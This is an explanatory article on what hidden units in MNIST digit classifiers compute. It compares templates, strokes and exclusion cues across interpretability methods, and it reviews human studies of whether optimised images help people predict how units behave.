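A milder prior for MNIST, which is easier to defend, allows only images that are weighted sums of training digits. This forces the always-black border pixels to zero and removes every pattern orthogonal to all the digits. For a first-layer unit, we can check that nothing relevant is lost, because removing these patterns from the unit's weights doesn't change its response to any training digit. But the prior won't remove all the speckle, because with tens of thousands of digits, some weighted sums cancel nearly all the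 strokes and leave faint differences between individual pixels, which the search can amplify.

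## What do digit classifiers compute when their units look like noise?

MLPs whose units nobody can interpret still classify more than 95% of new digits correctly, so the units must compute something useful. Introductory courses often lead students to expect units that detect parts of digits. In a common textbook example, four hidden units each detect one part of the outline of a 0 by giving large weights to the pixels in that part, and the output unit for 0 responds when all four are active. The example comes with a warning that a network need not work this way. 3Blue1Brown, which makes animated mathematics lessons, describes a similar hope that successive layers will detect edges, then loops and lines, and finally whole digits. That sequence still appears in University of Oxford lecture slides from November 2025.

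3Blue1Brown's own network doesn't fit the description. It has two hidden layers of 16 units and 13,002 weights and biases, and it classifies about 96% of new images correctly. A later lesson, *Analyzing our neural network*, shows that its first-layer weight images look "almost random", with some loose blobs but no small edges. Given an image of random noise, the network confidently classifies it as a 5. The lesson attributes this to the narrow training, in which every image was a clear, centred digit, so training never pushed the network towards uncertain outputs.

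Sixteen units may be too few for edge detectors. A layer would need 36 units to detect edges in four orientations at nine positions, and later layers receive only what the first layer passes on. The lesson shows only first-layer weights, so it provides no evidence about whether the second hidden layer detects loops. Erhan and colleagues saw strokes, parts and whole digits in successive layers, but only in a network with unsupervised pre-training.

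### Units that rule digits out

One way to find out what a network computes is to prune it until it is small enough to read. Researchers can often delete well over 95% of a network's weights without lowering its accuracy. For an MNIST classifier, they can then draw every remaining connection and show each first-layer unit as an image of its weights. The drawing completely describes the pruned network, but not the original.

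A reader who studied one of these drawings wrote on an online forum that the network seemed to work mostly by ruling out digits. Two of its units respond to ink in the centre, near the corners or at the extreme edges, where a 0 has none. The reader called these units not-a-0 detectors and found others that count against 1, 3, 4 or 9.

The optimised image of a not-a-0 detector would look meaningless. For a first-layer unit, this image is the unit's weight image, so it would have bright patches in the centre, near the corners and along the edges. Ink there would be evidence against a 0, but together the patches don't look like any digit.

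A not-a-4 detector is different from a 4 detector with a negative outgoing weight. Let s measure how well an image matches a 4, with negative values for a poor match. A 4 detector outputs ReLU(s), which is zero for every poor match, whether the image is slightly wrong or very wrong. A not-a-4 detector outputs ReLU(−s), which grows as the match gets worse.

One pruned network recognises the digit 2 purely by elimination. Its score for 2 is −2.39 for every image, so it answers 2 only when all nine other scores are lower. This works because a classifier's answer depends only on the differences between the scores. Activation maximisation would fail on this output unit because its gradient is zero everywhere.

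Some of the cues depend on how the makers of MNIST positioned the digits. They shifted each one so that its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, is at the centre of the image. Suppose a 1 is a vertical line 20 pixels tall, and a 7 is the same line with a 10-pixel bar across the top. The 1 has its centre of mass halfway down, so it ends 10 pixels below the centre of the image. The 7 has its centre of mass only

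(20 × 10 + 10 × 0) / 30 = 6.7

pixels from the top, so it ends 13.3 pixels below the centre, less than a pixel from the border. Ink near the bottom edge is therefore evidence against a 1, and the forum reader found two units that use it to tell a 7 from a 1. The 7 also starts lower than the 1, which would explain why the network treats blank rows at the top as a sign of a 7. A 3 has most of its ink on the right, so centring moves it to the left, and the long tail of a 2 reaches an area on the right that a 3 never does.

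The forum reader guessed that a network with so few layers and no convolution may have to use such simple cues. Pruning could also favour them, because detecting a handful of border pixels takes fewer weights than detecting the shape of a whole stroke. The explanation of the cues themselves is easier to check than either of these reasons, by retraining the network on digits centred differently.

### Whole-digit templates

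Researchers at the AI company Anthropic turned to MNIST because they expected it to be easier than language models. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), they write that a classifier with no hidden layer is fairly simple to understand because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but with even one hidden layer, the units "appear inscrutable". They suspected superposition, so they used dictionary learning to express each image's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, which might be easier to interpret than single units.

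The team tried several versions of dictionary learning on ReLU MLPs with one to three layers of 16 to 64 units. Many of the resulting directions were easy to interpret, and each of these corresponded to a single digit. Often several directions corresponded to the same digit, matching slightly different ways of drawing it. The team saw no directions for edges, lines or loops.

A small network could plausibly learn templates of whole digits. A classifier with no hidden layer has only one template per digit, so having several is a natural improvement. Templates also suit superposition because each image contains only one digit, so few templates need to be active at once. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.3, an image that activates one direction with strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.3 in each of the others, which is easy to ignore. With ten active directions, the false signals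 could add up to 3.

The team nevertheless doubted that these were the network's "true features", since they might just be clusters of similar images. If a layer used 50 features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows to 50 directions and then level off. The team varied both the number of directions and the number active at once, but found no such bend.

Reconstructing the activations accurately required either many active directions per image or a dictionary about as large as the dataset. A dictionary that large is poor evidence of what the network computes, because for any network it could store each training image's activations as a separate direction and reconstruct the image's activations from that direction alone.

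The team's best evidence that the templates were real came from the output weights, through which a direction for 0 raised the score for 0, and likewise for the other digits. But a mere cluster could produce the same result. The class scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so averaging the activations for a group of 0s gives the average of their scores. If the network classifies all of them correctly, that average is highest for 0.

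Dictionary learning may also favour templates over parts, because it rewards using few directions per image. A digit made of four strokes needs one active direction as a template but four as separate strokes. Parts would still work better in a small dictionary, because several digits can share a stroke, but a large dictionary favours templates. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary and suggests that small networks may lack crisp abstractions.

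### Which digits are we comparing?

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) use real images to interpret an MLP with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units. For each hidden unit, they average the training images that activate it, average those that don't, and take the difference. The resulting map shows where ink is correlated with activation. But because the map is built from images of digits, it contains digit shapes whatever the unit computes. If a unit responded to only one pixel in the centre, its map would still contain blurred shapes from the digits that tend to have ink there.

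The analysis of the output weights is more informative. No digit depends on a single hidden unit. For example, one unit strongly raises the score for 3 and another lowers it, while 6 has some of the strongest negative weights of all. These negative weights may be more evidence for elimination, but the sign of a weight alone doesn't show whether a unit counts against a digit. If a unit has a weight of −3 to the score for 6 and −5 to every other score, its activity makes the answer 6 more likely.

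Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, look for sets of pixels that matter jointly. They convert each pixel to −1 or 1 and, for a set S, compute a number proportional to

average over images of f(x) × (product of the pixels in S)

where f is the network's output. A large value means that the output tends to vary with the product. Testing every set would be impossible, so their algorithm discards whole groups of sets whose combined contribution is too small. It also skips pixels that only repeat what the others in the set already provide.

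In a three-layer ReLU MLP trained on MNIST, when the images contained only 0s and 8s, the most important pixels formed the inner bar of the 8. For 7s and 1s, they were the top bar of the 7 and the pixels that reflect its width and angle. With all ten digits, the important pixels traced each digit's general boundary. A top bar is less useful in that case because other digits have one too.

So part of the disagreement over strokes may come from which digits are compared. The boundary result also fits the forum reader's idea that the network uses how far each digit extends from the centre, though it doesn't show that individual units do this.

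Reing and colleagues applied the same analysis to hidden units in networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout led to smaller sets of important units and more redundancy between units. Images of single units might therefore be more informative in networks trained with dropout.

### Reading strokes from the weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the network so that its weights would be easier to read. The trouble with a ReLU, they explain in *Weight-based interpretability*, is that the only way to compute its output is to provide an input and see what happens. They replaced it with a product of two weighted sums. Hidden unit k has two lists of weights, wₖ and uₖ, and outputs

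(wₖ·x)(uₖ·x)

The score for a digit adds up these products with outgoing weights pₖ. Each product can also be written as xᵀ(wₖuₖᵀ)x, so the whole score is

xᵀQx, where Q = p₁w₁u₁ᵀ + p₂w₂u₂ᵀ + …

Q is a square table with an entry for every pair of inputs. The entries for (i, j) and (j, i) both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so replacing each with their average doesn't change the score. That makes Q symmetric, and every symmetric table has a full set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, which we can choose to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. With their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, they give

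Q = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying by xᵀ on the left and x on the right gives

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …

This is exact for every input. For example, a unit that multiplies two pixels can be written as x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The positive term raises the output as the pixels' total brightness increases, and the negative term lowers it as the difference between them grows.

The optimised image for the digit's score is the top eigenvector, as with Berkes and Wiskott's quadratic units at a very large norm, so it can be found without a search. The other eigenvectors show what the optimised image leaves out, including the patterns that lower the score. The actual MNIST model, however, applies a linear map to the pixels before the bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues decompose the score after that map and project the eigenvectors back to pixels, so the top picture may not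 be exactly the optimised image.

Each eigenvector image has positive and negative regions. A digit makes a large contribution when its ink falls mostly in one kind of region, because ink in positive regions and ink in negative regions cancel before the sum is squared. Because of the squaring, swapping the positive and negative regions makes no difference. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the contribution raises or lowers the score.

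The images for MNIST contain all three kinds of pattern that the other methods found:

- Strokes: the two strongest positive eigenvectors for 5 match its horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two match its bottom part.
- Templates: the second positive eigenvector for 6 matches the whole digit.
- Exclusion cues: the strongest negative eigenvector for 4 matches a part that would turn the 4 into a 9.

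Pearce and colleagues also examined how these patterns contribute to individual classifications. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative patterns lowered the score for 5 much less than they lowered the other scores. The negative patterns hardly mattered for a 2 that looked like a 7. Its straight top and slanted stroke matched the main pattern for 7 better than the patterns for 2, and the network called it a 7.

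#### How stable are the patterns?

When Pearce and colleagues trained networks of the same size several times, the top eigenvectors for a digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, with higher values for larger networks. This is an angle of roughly 26 to 37 degrees, while two random 784-pixel images centred on zero would be almost perpendicular. Random images are a weak comparison, though, because digit-like images already have much in common. Studying the score for a digit still has a clear advantage over studying a single unit, because the score has a counterpart in a retrained network and the unit does not.

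Few of the patterns matter for accuracy. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, so a full description of the classifier is much more manageable than the size of Q suggests.

How clear the patterns look depends on training. Without added noise in the training images, the top eigenvectors overfit, concentrating on certain outlying pixels. Adding random noise made these eigenvectors look more like digits. Neither dropout nor random shifts, rotations or blurring prevented the overfitting. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed many of the weaker eigenvectors but had little effect on how the rest looked. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether noise reduces or increases the number of important eigenvectors.

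The odd pixels in networks trained without noise can affect classification. Pearce and colleagues built a mask from edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding it to real digits made the network misclassify many of them as the digit the researchers had chosen. In this case, an image that looked like an artefact would have accurately shown something the network uses.

A second mask, for a network trained with noise, illustrates another way that images become unreadable. They wanted it to activate one eigenvector for 3 without activating any of the other main patterns. The eigenvector looked like a 3, but the mask didn't. Suppose two patterns v₁ and v₂ of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8. An image that activates v₁ but not v₂ can be proportional to

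v₁ − 0.8v₂

which removes most of what the patterns have in common. With ten patterns to separate, what remains may be hard to recognise. An image that excites one feature selectively can therefore look less like that feature than an image that excites several at once.

These results come from a bilinear network, so we can't infer from them what a ReLU network learns. The decomposition also has to start from a meaningful output. In a shallow classifier, the ten digit scores serve this purpose, but for layers deep inside a network, Pearce and colleagues use directions from dictionary learning, which again depend on a dataset. They add that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning.

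### Averaging gradients over real images

For ordinary ReLU networks, it is possible to collect the gradients at many real images. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use a table called the *average gradient outer product*. For a network with one output f and n training images, it is

G = (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training images

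The entry for pixels i and j is the average product of the two derivatives. On the diagonal are the average squared derivatives, which measure how strongly small changes to each pixel affect the output. Squaring matters because a pixel that raises the output for half of the images and lowers it for the other half could have an average derivative of zero. For any direction z of length 1,

zᵀGz = average of (∇f(x)·z)²

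so the top eigenvector of G is the direction in which small changes affect the output most, on average over real images.

We can also calculate G for a hidden unit, and it can distinguish units that activation maximisation cannot. Of the four-pixel units discussed earlier, u responds to either pair of pixels, and u′ needs more than one pair at full brightness. At norm 2, both have the same optimised image, with all pixels lit. If a third of the images in a dataset have only the left pair lit, a third only the right pair and a third all four, the top eigenvector of G is also the same for both units, with all pixels equal. But u has a second eigenvector, (½, ½, −½, −½), with an eigenvalue of 2/3, because brightening one pair while darkening the other changes u whenever only one pair is lit. For u′ that eigenvalue is zero, if we count the gradient of a ReLU as zero at its threshold.

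#### A link to the weights

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes a layer's weights reflect the same table:

WᵀW ∝ G

Here G uses the gradient with respect to the layer's input. For the first layer, each entry of WᵀW corresponds to a pair of pixels and sums the products of their weights over all the units. Rotating W replaces each unit's weight image with a mixture of the units' images. A suitable rotation could make every image look like noise without changing WᵀW, so a layer can have a clear structure that none of its individual units shows.

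Tests of the link used ReLU MLPs with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 121 tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two tables was above 0.85. In four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97. In the tabular experiments, the first-layer weights started close to zero, which reduces the influence of leftover random weights, so the correlation may be lower in a network with ordinary starting weights.

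Both tables can expose surprising cues. In one experiment, every truck photograph had a small gold star in the corner and every plane photograph had a black one. An MLP with five hidden layers relied on the star alone. Another network of the same depth detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but its tables highlighted the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in all test photographs with those of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, which is much stronger evidence that the network relied on them than the picture alone.

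#### Where the link fails

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the match is typically high but imperfect, and depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. It uses a version of the link that raises G to a power. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the correct power is 1/L in linear networks with L layers, if the layers' starting weights are suitably balanced. This is easiest to see when each layer just multiplies its input by s. Then WᵀW is s² for the first layer, and the gradient of the whole network is sᴸ. Squaring the gradient gives s²ᴸ, and raising that to the power 1/L gives s².

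For ReLU networks, they give a counterexample in which no power works. The network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on data where each combination of input signs is equally common. Its two units read one input each, so WᵀW has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But both units are on for a quarter of the data, so G has positive off-diagonal entries. Adding a third unit with weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero makes WᵀW exactly proportional to G, so a perfect match does not guarantee that every unit affects the output.

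Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a replacement from the fact that training with weight decay stops changing the weights once the decay and the pull of the data balance. If λ is the strength of the decay, h the layer's input for one image and g the gradient of that image's loss with respect to h, then at that point

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of g hᵀ

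In ReLU MLPs with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, this generally matched the final weights better than G did. It needs weight decay, and it matches the weights poorly for most of training.

They also constructed a case in which G fails almost completely to match the weights. A network with squaring units learns the function 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but nearly all of its data is the single input (1, 1, 0, 0). Small changes to x₃ and x₄ have almost no effect at that input, so G contains little besides x₁ and x₂. The weights, however, act mostly on x₃ and x₄, because their product has a coefficient 50 times larger. The cosine similarity between G and WᵀW was below 0.07, compared with 0.99 for the replacement formula. An average over data can thus miss something that a network computes only for rare inputs. G still correctly summarizes the network's average sensitivity, even when it doesn't match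 the weights.

### Templates, strokes or elimination?

| Source | Network | What the method examines | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reading | pruned ReLU MLP | weights of single units | mostly exclusion cues |
| Anthropic | ReLU MLPs with 1 to 3 layers | directions in a layer's activations | whole-digit templates |
| Reing and colleagues | 3-layer ReLU MLP | sets of input pixels | strokes for two digits, boundaries for ten |
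| Pearce and colleagues | one bilinear layer | contributions to each digit's score | strokes, templates and exclusion cues |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because "support for one digit" and "evidence against another" can describe the same weights. Only differences between scores matter, so a unit that raises the score for 7 by 1 has the same effect on the answer as one that lowers the other nine scores by 1. Anthropic's researchers named each direction after the digit it supports, while the forum reader named each unit after the digit it opposes.

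The choice of analysis method can also change which patterns appear in the same network. Suppose a score is (d₁·x)² + (d₂·x)², where d₁ and d₂ are two ways of drawing a 7, each with norm 1 and with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Dictionary learning might recover d₁ and d₂ as separate templates. But eigenvectors must be orthogonal, so an eigendecomposition gives one image proportional to d₁ + d₂, with eigenvalue 1.6, and another proportional to d₁ − d₂, with eigenvalue 0.4. The sum looks like an average 7. The difference contains only the strokes that distinguish the two styles, and someone could easily mistake it for a stroke detector.

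Other differences probably come from the networks. A squared term responds equally to a pattern and its negative, which a single ReLU unit can't do. Training with noise makes bilinear patterns more digit-like, and pruning may favour cues that need few pixels. No study in the table applied all of these methods to one network, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

The evidence on depth is even weaker. Anthropic's templates came from networks with up to three layers, so a few extra layers apparently didn't produce detectors for loops or lines, though these networks were also very narrow. The star and lipstick experiments suggest that deep MLPs can also use simple cues. This is only weak evidence against the forum reader's guess that shallowness forces a network to use them, because the star was a perfect and very easy clue. In Erhan and colleagues' 2010 comparison, networks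 of the same depth gave very different images with and without pre-training, which suggests that training can matter more than depth.

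## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its image?

If an optimised image shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new pictures. Several experiments have tested this, all on networks trained on photographs.

*Feature Visualization* argues for activation maximisation on the grounds that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs' faces, so a viewer can't tell whether the activation depends on the eyes, the fur or the entire face. But if only eyes raise the activation, drawing fur doesn't help gradient ascent increase it.

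The argument is sound for a first-layer unit. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 are always equally bright in the data, but the unit gives pixel 2 a weight of zero. Both pixels will be bright in the real images that excite the unit, but the gradient at pixel 2 is zero. The argument is less clear for deeper units, because the optimised image may blend several patterns and an image prior can bring the fur back. Even if the image isolates the cause, a viewer still has to recognise it.

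### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can predict the responses of hidden units. They used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, and treated each filter as one unit by averaging its activation over all positions. A trial in the main version went as follows:

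1. The screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it very weakly.
2. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The viewer chose the photograph that activates the unit more and rated their own confidence.
4. The program revealed the right answer.

The reference images were either optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, ten people judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimised images and, when they were right, answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

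Optimised images clearly helped, but if they isolate causes better than photographs do, one might have expected them to help more than photographs did. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the new pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mainly need to cover how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good answer if the question is which references are more useful, but it doesn't settle whether optimised images isolate causes better. A viewer who wrongly thinks the eye unit responds to fur will still choose the dog over the bus, so this task can't distinguish causes from correlates.

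### Covering part of a photograph

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task that comes closer to a causal test (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered one part at a time with a 90×90-pixel square, filled with the average colour of the area it hid. They kept the two versions that activated the unit most and least. Viewers studied nine reference images and then had to choose which version activates the unit more.

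Both versions come from the same photograph, so knowing that the unit prefers pictures of dogs isn't enough to choose between them. Suppose the unit responds to eyes, and one square hides the eyes while the other hides only fur. A viewer who thinks the unit responds to fur will choose wrongly. The experimenter changes one part of the picture, leaves the rest alone and looks at how the unit responds, which is the normal way to test a causal claim.

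The experiment used 18 units of GoogLeNet and 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference. The workers were right in 67% of trials with optimised images (the paper's abstract gives 68%) and 60% with no references. Their accuracy was 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

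| Experiment | Optimised images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | near 50% |
| Second experiment, same display | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | not tested |
| Second experiment, one strongly activating reference | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covering task, crowd workers | 67 ± 4% | 67 ± 3% | 60 ± 3% |
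| Covering task, two experts | 69 ± 5% | 73 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The margins are two standard errors. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Optimised images and photographs each had a utility of 7 percentage points for the crowd workers in the covering task. If we assume that viewers either know the answer or flip a coin, 67% correct means they know it in about a third of trials, and 60% means they know it in a fifth.

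Some rules that use no information about the unit did almost as well as the workers. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the version whose square hides the less varied region. Workers who saw optimised images also agreed little with one another, apparently because they interpreted the same images differently. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14, compared with 0.33 for workers who saw photographs.

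The covering task also has weaknesses. If a large square hides both the eyes and the fur around them, knowing exactly which one activates the unit doesn't help the viewer. In some trials, the two versions differed little in activation, and people tended to do worse on those. Optimised images may therefore contain causal information that this task was too coarse to detect, but people who used them had no measurable advantage over people who used photographs.

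Other kinds of optimised image might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a covering task with 174 online participants, in which accuracy depended significantly on both the visualisation method and the network. The 67% is therefore a result for one method on one network. In a study of 58 people, *VITAL* found that its images were easier to describe than those of earlier methods. This doesn't show that people can predict a unit's behaviour from them, because someone can describe a picture of a candle without knowing how the unit will respond when the candle is covered.

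### Experts, hand-picked units and lucky eliminations

Expertise seems to matter little. Ten of the 23 people in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment knew convolutional networks well, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other 13. In the covering task, the two experts, who were the paper's first authors and had designed the task, did slightly better than the crowd workers. Their advantage was larger with photographs than with optimised images.

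Published examples may also show unusually clear units. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked for clarity, mostly from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. Viewers did slightly but not significantly better on these than on the 36 random ones, though with only nine units the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The second experiment sampled all its 80 units at random, and accuracy with optimised images was ten points lower than in the first. Hand-picking can't explain the whole gap, since even if viewers had scored perfectly on the nine chosen units, their accuracy on the rest would have been about 78%, still higher than in the second experiment.

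In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out a more serious problem, which is that viewers in the two-photograph task can succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the new photographs does too, the other must be the answer. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Viewers should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

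Scores from this task are therefore too high, and by different amounts for different networks. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead once each score is compared with its own baseline. But elimination is unlikely to explain why people score higher with photographs than with optimised images. When Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, they still scored 73% with photographs and 64% with optimised images.

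### Less extreme photographs

The researchers made all of these tasks as easy as they could by taking the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made the two-photograph task slightly harder for units in two networks. They kept the same references but took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations instead of the very top.

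Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of other photographs do, so the unit's response to it is hardly typical. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not reliably easy to interpret in the harder one.

The test would be unfair if the unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and another just below. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This is some evidence against that possibility, but two unrelated features can produce overlapping activations that form a single peak. Whether the unit responds to one thing or two, someone who relies on the optimised image would be wrong about many photographs that strongly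 activate it.

### Are larger networks easier to read?

A larger network has more units, so it might not need to store several features in each. The same 2023 study compared nine networks that had between 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) and 89 million, and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. It collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, all nine networks scored about 80% on the easy task, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

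Photographs helped viewers more than optimised images did in every network where the study compared them. One of these networks was a ResNet-50 with adversarially robust training, whose optimised images look recognisable without a prior. These images were substantially more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, so clearer pictures seem to help viewers, but photographs still helped far more.

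Colin and colleagues gave viewers no alternatives to choose from, so viewers could not answer by elimination. They tested directions found by dictionary learning in six vision transformers, using an optimised image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature appears in them. Some viewers clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. The clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. A transformer trained with labels scored highest, ahead of four general-purpose models of about the same size that perform better on many tasks.

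Viewers were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest pointing score, so confidence is poor evidence that a viewer has understood an image. Everyone saw the optimised image and the photographs together, so the study can't show how much the optimised image contributed.

### Replacing the viewers with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with people would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore automated the two-photograph task in 2024. They used DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let s⁺(q) be the average similarity of a new photograph q to the strongly activating references, and s⁻(q) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If a is the photograph that really activates the unit more and b is the other,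 the program's estimated chance of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[(s⁺(a) − s⁻(a)) − (s⁺(b) − s⁻(b))])

where σ is the sigmoid and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Because the human figures are noisy, the researchers estimated that no measure could do much better than 0.82. They also used the scores to predict which units people would find easy or hard, choosing the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two networks. In a new experiment with 236 people, the high-scoring units were easier than random units and the low-scoring units were harder. When the references were optimised images, the method also ranked networks much as people did.

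Without human participants, researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, which goes further than the 2023 finding that a network's size doesn't help people predict its units' behaviour. Average scores dipped in the early layers, rose through most of the network, and fell again near the end.

The program reproduces people's answers, but it shares the task's limitations. It compares pictures without testing what causes the activation, so it too would choose the dog over the bus. A unit can also be predictable without having learned anything. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

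Other automatic measures are similar. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed simulated viewers, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly a set of examples shares a theme and checks the scores with user studies. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest models that process both images and text as a next step. The AI models that rated the EnergyDPS images judged only their clarity and did not predict activations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which deals with text, describes shortcuts in evaluation data that can inflate automated scores.

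### What this means for MLPs

None of these experiments asked people to predict how units in a plain MLP behave from optimised images, and there may be no published study that does. The experiments used convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on photographs. The closest cases are a few of the 835 automatically scored networks, such as ResMLP, which rely mainly on fully connected layers. But unlike a plain MLP, these networks cut a photograph into patches and apply the same weights to each, and a program scored them using photographs as references.

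Presumably, people would do worse with a digit classifier. The method from *Feature Visualization* was developed on GoogLeNet and produces some of the clearest optimised images available, yet those images added only 7 points in the covering task. An image that looks like static gives a viewer less information.

Digits do have one advantage, though. A unit in an MLP reads fixed pixel positions, so a viewer can lay a digit over the optimised image and see how well they overlap. That is impossible for a GoogLeNet filter averaged over all positions. For a first-layer unit, the overlap even gives the exact answer, because the unit's weighted sum is higher for digit x than for digit y whenever

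w·x > w·y

A program that compares these two numbers would be right every time, even if the weight image w looked like noise. A person given the same image might do no better than chance, because nobody can add up 784 products by eye. Poor human predictions can therefore mean either that the image lacks the information or that people can't extract it.

A researcher can separate these possibilities for a deeper unit by having a program choose whichever digit overlaps more with the optimised image, then comparing its accuracy with people's. If the program does well and people don't, the image contains information about ordinary digits that people fail to see. If both do badly, the image may still be the unit's true maximum, but neither looking at it nor measuring its overlap with real digits is enough to predict how the unit responds to them.

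The covering task would also need care on MNIST, because most of a digit image is black, so one square may hide a whole stroke while the other hides nothing. People could then score well without using the optimised image, by always choosing the version with more of the digit visible. Without a group that sees no reference images, like the one in the 2021 experiment, researchers could easily mistake a high score for understanding of the unit.

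## How can a correctly found maximum mislead about ordinary inputs?

Even when a search finds a unit's true maximum, the unit may respond quite differently to real data. A network with a single input x is enough to show this. Suppose the training data lie between 0 and 1, but the search may try anything from 0 to 3:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 2)

u = h₁ + 4h₂

On the training data, the unit u falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1, so it responds most to small inputs. Its maximum of 4 is at x = 3, which alone would suggest that it detects large inputs. That maximum comes entirely from h₂, which is off for every training input. Training wouldn't correct this, because the gradients for the weights into and out of h₂ are zero whenever it is off, as they are for the weights of always-black border pixels. Restarts may not help either. A search that starts inside the data ends at x = 0, which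 describes the unit's ordinary behaviour well, but anyone who keeps only the highest activation discards that result.

According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), trained ReLU MLPs become almost linear along any line from the origin soon after the line leaves the range of the training data. If the activation is rising at that point, its maximum along the line is wherever the search has to stop. Smoother nonlinearities don't necessarily prevent this. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output kept growing in both directions.

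An image can be outside the range of the data without having a large norm. For example, if all its ink is in border pixels that no MNIST digit uses, it can have the same norm as a digit and still be orthogonal to every digit in the dataset.

### Do optimised images take the same route as photographs?

The small network's hidden units reveal the problem, because x = 0.5 activates u through h₁ and x = 3 activates it through h₂. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in an unaltered network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They studied its class units because we know what each should respond to.

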